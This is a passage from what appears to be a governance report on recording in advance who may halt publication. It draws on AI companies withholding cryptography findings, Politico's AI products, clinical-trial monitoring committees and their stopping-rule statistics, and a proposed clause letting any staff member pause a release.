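Either company may have had an internal rule that it hasn't published, so the last three rows are only a reasonable guess. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a more general set of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, cited it on 5 December as a promise to act responsibly,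 but that promise is too broad to settle who may publish an attack on encryption, or when.

The government's role is harder to establish. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

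The companies announced no pause in their statement and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the NSA did make the request, it was an improvised stop. No public document establishes whether the companies were free to refuse.

The public warnings were also confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades on 2 December, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices stated that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on newer encryption two days earlier. Cryptocurrency prices plunged that week. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the process "messy and confusing"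 and notes that the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation online.

An earlier agreement on who would announce such a finding, and in how much detail, might have prevented some of the confusion, though not all of it, because any warning about a secret weakness will start rumours. It could also have set a date for reviewing the decision to withhold the methods. The companies have not announced such a date or said who will decide, so the hold could last for years without anyone choosing to extend it.

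### What recording in advance changes

If the authority to stop publication is recorded in advance, people argue about it when less is at stake. The workshop's organisers, for example, did not have to talk Sakana out of publishing its most successful paper. Politico's journalists had a right to oversight but no power to block publication, so they had to win an arbitration while Report-Builder stayed available to subscribers.

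People also choose fairer grounds for stopping a work when they don't yet know whom those grounds will help. In October, the institute's director can easily agree that an unsourced figure is reason enough to hold back a briefing. The same rule may seem pedantic in November, when a funder is waiting for a briefing with an unsourced figure as its headline. Sakana and the organisers chose their ground for stopping the papers before they knew whether any of them would do well.

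A written power also makes it harder to punish the person who uses it. The gas workers whom Weber and colleagues interviewed found it easier to stop a job when they could point to a policy. If a manager marked down the institute's reviewer for holding back briefings, the manager would have to explain why using a board-approved power counts as poor work. The manager could still find another pretext, so the reviewer may need an ally. At Politico the union brought the case, so no journalist had to take on management alone.

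Finally, a record makes it possible to interpret an absence of stops. If nobody at the institute had the power to hold a briefing, a year without holds would reveal nothing about the briefings. Once the record names a reviewer and the log shows what they read, the board can work out how many holds to expect. On the institute's earlier figures, 2% of briefings are seriously faulty, and the reviewer stops 60% of those and 5% of the sound ones. The chance that the reviewer holds any given briefing is therefore

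*0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.061*

or about 6%. With eight high-stakes briefings a week, the chance of no holds in four weeks is 0.939³², or about 13%, so one quiet month means little. The chance of no holds in 13 weeks is about 0.1%. After a quarter without a single hold, the board should ask whether the drafts have improved, or whether the reviewer has stopped reading them or become afraid to act.

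Outsiders can't draw such conclusions about the NSA. VandeHei reports that the agency sometimes slows the release of AI models, which in some ways amounts to "a secret regulatory regime". While the power and its use stay secret, a month without a known stop could mean either that the agency had no objections or that it raised them privately.

### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long written down in advance the authority to stop a trial. In a large trial, some patients receive a new drug and others a placebo or the usual treatment. Someone has to monitor the results as they accumulate over months or years, in case the drug is harming patients or works so well that it would be wrong to keep it from the comparison group.

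Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor, which is usually the company or institution running the trial. The committee can see how each group of patients is doing, while the people running the trial normally can't. Its charter sets out who its members are, when they meet, which data they see and whom they advise. The charter or the trial's protocol also contains the stopping rules, which the researchers and the committee settle before anyone compares the groups.

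The rules have to be set in advance because checking the data repeatedly makes mistakes more likely. Under a common statistical test, a difference between the groups counts as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If the drug does nothing, a single test therefore gives a false positive in 5% of trials.

Suppose a committee runs this test five times, at equal intervals, and stops the trial at the first positive result. In 1,000 trials of useless drugs, the false positives would build up roughly like this:

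| Look at the data | New false positives | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 83 |
| 3 | 24 | 107 |
| 4 | 19 | 126 |
| 5 | 16 | 142 |

The false-positive rate has risen from 5% to about 14%, although every test used the 5% level. If each look used only new patients, the rate would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The actual rate is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results of consecutive looks tend to agree.

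The committee can bring the false-positive rate back to 5% by using a stricter test at each look. With five looks, a level of about 1.6% each time is enough. Another common rule requires a result at the first look that chance would produce only about once in 200,000 trials, then relaxes to about 4% by the last. Either rule controls the error only if the researchers commit to it before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever level gave the answer they wanted.

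A publisher can make a similar mistake by asking for opinions until it gets one it likes. The institute's reviewer misses 40% of serious faults. Suppose a director is allowed to show a briefing with a serious fault to up to three readers, one after another, and publish it as soon as one finds nothing wrong. If each reader also has a 40% chance of missing the fault, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The standing record should therefore state in advance whose opinion counts, and the log should include every opinion.

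The parallel with trials doesn't extend to simple factual errors. A reviewer who notices the wrong figure in the housing briefing on the fifth reading has found a real fault, and needs no stronger evidence than on the first. Repeated readings are a problem mainly for uncertain judgements, such as whether a sentence is unfair to someone. But nobody can calculate a threshold for unfairness as a statistician can for a trial.

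Monitoring committees also tend to have less formal power than the institute's reviewer. They usually recommend that a trial stop and leave the final decision to the sponsor, which this report counts as advice. Sponsors have strong reasons to follow it, because one that ignored a warning about harm would have to answer to regulators and ethics boards. A publisher that ignores its reviewer may not have to answer to anyone, so it needs a binding hold.

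### The case against recording in advance

An organisation can show regulators and customers a record of who has the authority to stop publication, ignore it when it becomes inconvenient, and blame the named reviewer when something goes wrong. Even a sincere policy may not be binding. OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from its disclosure policy, and notes that the policy "does not create a contract" or give anyone rights.

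The Politico case shows why this objection is serious and how an organisation can answer it. Management launched two products in breach of its own contract, but the arbitrator could judge management's conduct against that contract, and both products ended. A record is therefore more useful if someone outside management can enforce it. At the institute, the board has that role. Enforcement after publication is still slow, so the institute also relies on its publishing system to block held briefings.

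Fixed grounds for stopping work can also miss problems that their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic and OpenAI had written policies for flaws in software, but their models then found flaws in mathematics. A reviewer with a fixed list would have the same trouble with a new kind of fault.

The record should settle who decides and what happens in the meantime, but leave the grounds for stopping fairly open. Under the institute's record, "any serious doubt" is enough. The ethics board that ended the Philadelphia trial of the drug block also needed this freedom, because it had at first considered the block clearly beneficial. People can still disagree about what is serious, which brings back some of the argument that a record is supposed to prevent, but the work stays on hold while they argue.

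Some improvised stops are good, and the one on the cryptography findings may well be an example. Publishing the methods could have helped attackers, and the companies restricted access without waiting for a rule. Requiring them to follow a formal procedure first might have done real harm.

The companies could improvise a stop because they already controlled the findings and only had to decide not to publish. The Post editor who wanted to pull the podcasts had no such control, and neither did the journalists at Politico. Improvisation works best for people at the top of an organisation, who have the least need for recorded authority. A junior employee who notices the same danger has to persuade someone else to stop publication, and may have only a few minutes to do it.

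### A short pause for anyone

The institute's record already lets any member of staff pause a briefing, but it covers only briefings. Suppose the institute tries out an AI-made podcast, and a researcher hears an invented quotation in the first episode five minutes before it goes out. The researcher has no recorded power to stop it. The institute could add a clause for such cases:

> Anyone on staff may pause any work the institute is about to publish, including work this record does not otherwise cover. They log the reason within two hours. By noon on the next working day, the expert on duty lifts the pause or turns it into a hold. If the expert does neither, the work stays paused and the system alerts the chair of the board. Nobody may pause the same version twice for the same reason.

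The noon deadline keeps the pause short by putting pressure on the expert, but the work is not released just because the deadline passes. The ban on repeated pauses prevents one stubborn colleague from blocking a work indefinitely after an expert has cleared it.

Logging the reason afterwards lets someone act on a well-founded suspicion before they can fully explain it. It also lets them invent a better reason later, which preset rules are meant to prevent in clinical trials. The log should therefore show both when the person paused the work and when they gave the reason. The expert should judge the work itself, however good or bad the explanation is, so that a pause made for a bad reason usually delays the work by a day at most.

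The board can read these entries every few months. If several people have paused podcasts over invented quotations, the board should add podcasts to the standing record and name someone to review them.

A clause giving staff the right to pause a product is useless unless they have a working control to pause it. Live Summaries ran outside Politico's normal content system, so a right to pause them might have made no difference on the night of the debate. The institute should not launch a new product until staff have tested that they can pause it.

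When a laboratory restricts access to a dangerous finding, fewer people can notice a reason not to release it. The laboratory should therefore give stop authority to at least one person with access who gains nothing from publication.
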